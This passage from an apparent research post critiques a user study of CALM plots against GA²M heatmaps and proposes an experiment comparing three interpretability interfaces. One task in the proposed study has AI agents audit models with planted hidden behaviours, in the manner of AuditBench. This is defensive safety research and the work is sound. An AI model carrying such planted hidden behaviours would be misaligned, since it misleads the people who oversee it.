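A GAM draws one curve for each fact, so it can't show that the hour affects bike rentals differently on working days and days off. A common extension, the GA²M, adds a heatmap for each important pair of facts. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces an alternative, CALM, which draws several curves for the same fact, such as one for working days and one for days off.

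In the paper's user study, 25 people used each kind of plot to answer two questions about the effect of the hour. They were right 54% of the time with CALM's curves and 34% with the GA²M's heatmaps, a significant difference. They also found CALM easier to use and felt more confident with it.

All participants used CALM first, as the researchers acknowledge. This could have biased the result in either direction, because participants knew the subject better by the time they reached the heatmaps but may have been tired. They also answered five warm-up questions with CALM's curves and none with heatmaps, which more clearly favours CALM. If participants had practised equally with both kinds of plot and half had started with each, any general effect of going second would have applied equally to both.

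The advantage seems to come almost entirely from people who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning. These 13 participants scored 65.4% with CALM and 30.8% with heatmaps. The published percentages imply that the other 12 gave 10 correct answers out of 24 with CALM and 9 out of 24 with heatmaps. The study is far too small to show that CALM suits experts but not novices. That is another claim about an interaction, and the estimate that CALM's advantage is about 30 points larger for the more experienced group has a standard error of roughly 19 points.

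### Other ways to get the wrong answer

Each interface should get the same number of development hours and the same practice cases. Researchers often know one interface much better than the others, especially if they built it, and without equal tuning a well-developed tool could beat a better idea that nobody has refined. Honesty steering was among the worst tools in AuditBench, but after other researchers rebuilt it, it matched the best prompting tool on some models.

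A time budget prevents an interface from scoring better only because its users worked longer. The budget has to include the time users spend reading the interface's output, and users with no interface should get the same total. Shymanski and colleagues gave every group seven and a half minutes for each set of ten problems.

An "I cannot tell" option separates knowledge from lucky guesses. Lincroft and colleagues made people choose one of four answers to each question, so someone who guessed every time would average 3.25 out of 13. However, Hase and Bansal had good reason to require an answer every time, since letting users skip cases can make an explanation that covers only easy ones look better than it is. Researchers can address both concerns by counting correct answers as a share of all cases, including skipped ones, and reporting wrong answers separately. They would then see whether an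 interface makes users answer wrongly when they would otherwise have chosen "I cannot tell".

Test cases should be new to the people who built the tools. Otherwise a tool may do well because its builders tuned it to those cases. Testing several target models makes it less likely that researchers will mistake a quirk of one model for a general strength of an interface.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. It matters especially here because an experiment with three interfaces and three tasks contains nine two-by-two interactions. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 37%. The nine overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Gelman describes interactions as an "escape valve" for researchers who don't find the main effect they expected.

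The researchers should also state in advance the largest difference they will ignore, because a non-significant result doesn't show that two interfaces are equally good. Lukassen and colleagues treated differences of up to about 5 points as negligible. When they compared an AI judge given the full explanation and data with one given only the basic facts, they found no significant benefit, but only 35% of the estimated probability fell within that range, so a worthwhile benefit remained possible.

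### A study of three interfaces on three tasks

The following study would test all of this at a realistic cost. It would compare three interfaces, which are a Jacobian lens, SAE feature pages and NLA descriptions. The users would be AI agents built on two models from different companies, which makes enough trials affordable but limits the conclusions to AI users. The targets would be Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, because researchers have already used NLAs with both. Each target would supply half the cases for each task.

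| Task | Cases | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect of an edit | 200 new claims made with CHIVE, half of them true | Says whether the claim is true |
| Decide whether to follow advice | 200 yes-or-no questions, half of which the target answers correctly | Accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones |
| Find a hidden behaviour | 60 models with different planted behaviours and 20 with none | Names the behaviour, or reports that there is none |

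The researchers plant 20 of the behaviours with conversations, 20 with invented documents and 20 by distillation, so that the result doesn't depend on a single training method. They give the 20 harmless models extra training on unrelated data and use them to check for false alarms. For the advice task, the researchers choose questions that are about as hard for the agents alone as for the target. They use separate pilot cases to adjust all three tasks until agents without an interface succeed 40% to 70% of the time, which leaves room for improvement.

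The experiment has five conditions: each of the three interfaces, a placebo, and no interface. For the placebo, a language model reads only the conversation and writes an imitation of interface output, using each interface's format in a third of the runs. An interface has to outperform the placebo to show that reading activations adds something to reading the text.

Before the test, the researchers spend 40 hours tuning each interface on the pilot cases, including a trial of two displays. They give the no-interface instructions the same tuning. They then freeze everything, check the questions for vocabulary that favours one interface, and publish their analysis plan. They create the test cases only after this.

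Every run starts with a fresh copy of the agent, so there are no order effects to balance. The agent may read and write up to 40,000 tokens in total for a prediction or a piece of advice and up to 100,000 for an audit, including everything the interface returns. For predictions, it sees the conversation but can't run the target. For audits, it can chat with the target in every condition. It gives one answer or chooses "I cannot tell", then rates its confidence. The researchers analyse the confidence ratings separately. A grader who doesn't know the condition scores the audits.

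Each case runs ten times in every condition, five with each kind of agent. That makes 480 × 5 × 10 = 24,000 runs. Of these, 4,000 are audits, about a third as many as Sheshadri and colleagues ran for AuditBench. The runs use at most 1.2 billion tokens, which would cost $2,400 at an average price of $2 per million. Building the tools and running the targets would cost extra.

To estimate the study's power, let $m$ be the number of cases, $k$ the runs per case and condition, and $\tau$ how much one interface's true lead over another varies from case to case (its standard deviation). The standard error of the average lead on a task is

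$$SE(\text{lead}) = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 2(0.24)/k}{m}}$$

If $\tau$ is 25 points, the standard error is 2.4 points for the two tasks with 200 cases and 3.7 points for audits. The standard error of an interaction is 3.3 points between the first two tasks, and 4.4 points between either of them and audits. Correcting for nine interactions raises the multiplier for 80% power from 2.8 to about 3.6, so the study could detect interactions of about 12 and 16 points respectively. Raising $k$ from 10 to 100 would reduce the standard error for audits only from 3.7 to 2.9 points, so extra money should go towards more models with different behaviours.

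The researchers would match interface X to one task and interface Y to another only if the results meet all of these conditions:

- X does better than Y on the first task, and Y does better than X on the second;
- the interaction remains significant after the correction;
- each interface beats both the placebo and no interface on the task they recommend it for;
- the pattern points the same way for both kinds of agent and both target models.

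If the confidence interval for one interface's lead over another includes zero and lies entirely within 10 points of it, the two would count as roughly interchangeable for that task. Any other result without a clear winner would count as undecided.

A study with people could then test only the reversal found with the agents, using two interfaces, two tasks and a no-interface group for each task. Detecting an interaction of 20 percentage points would take about 190 people per cell if each made one attempt, or 27 if each made 20 attempts and the correlation between attempts by the same person was 0.1. Participants who used both interfaces would practise equally with each, and half would start with one and half with the other.
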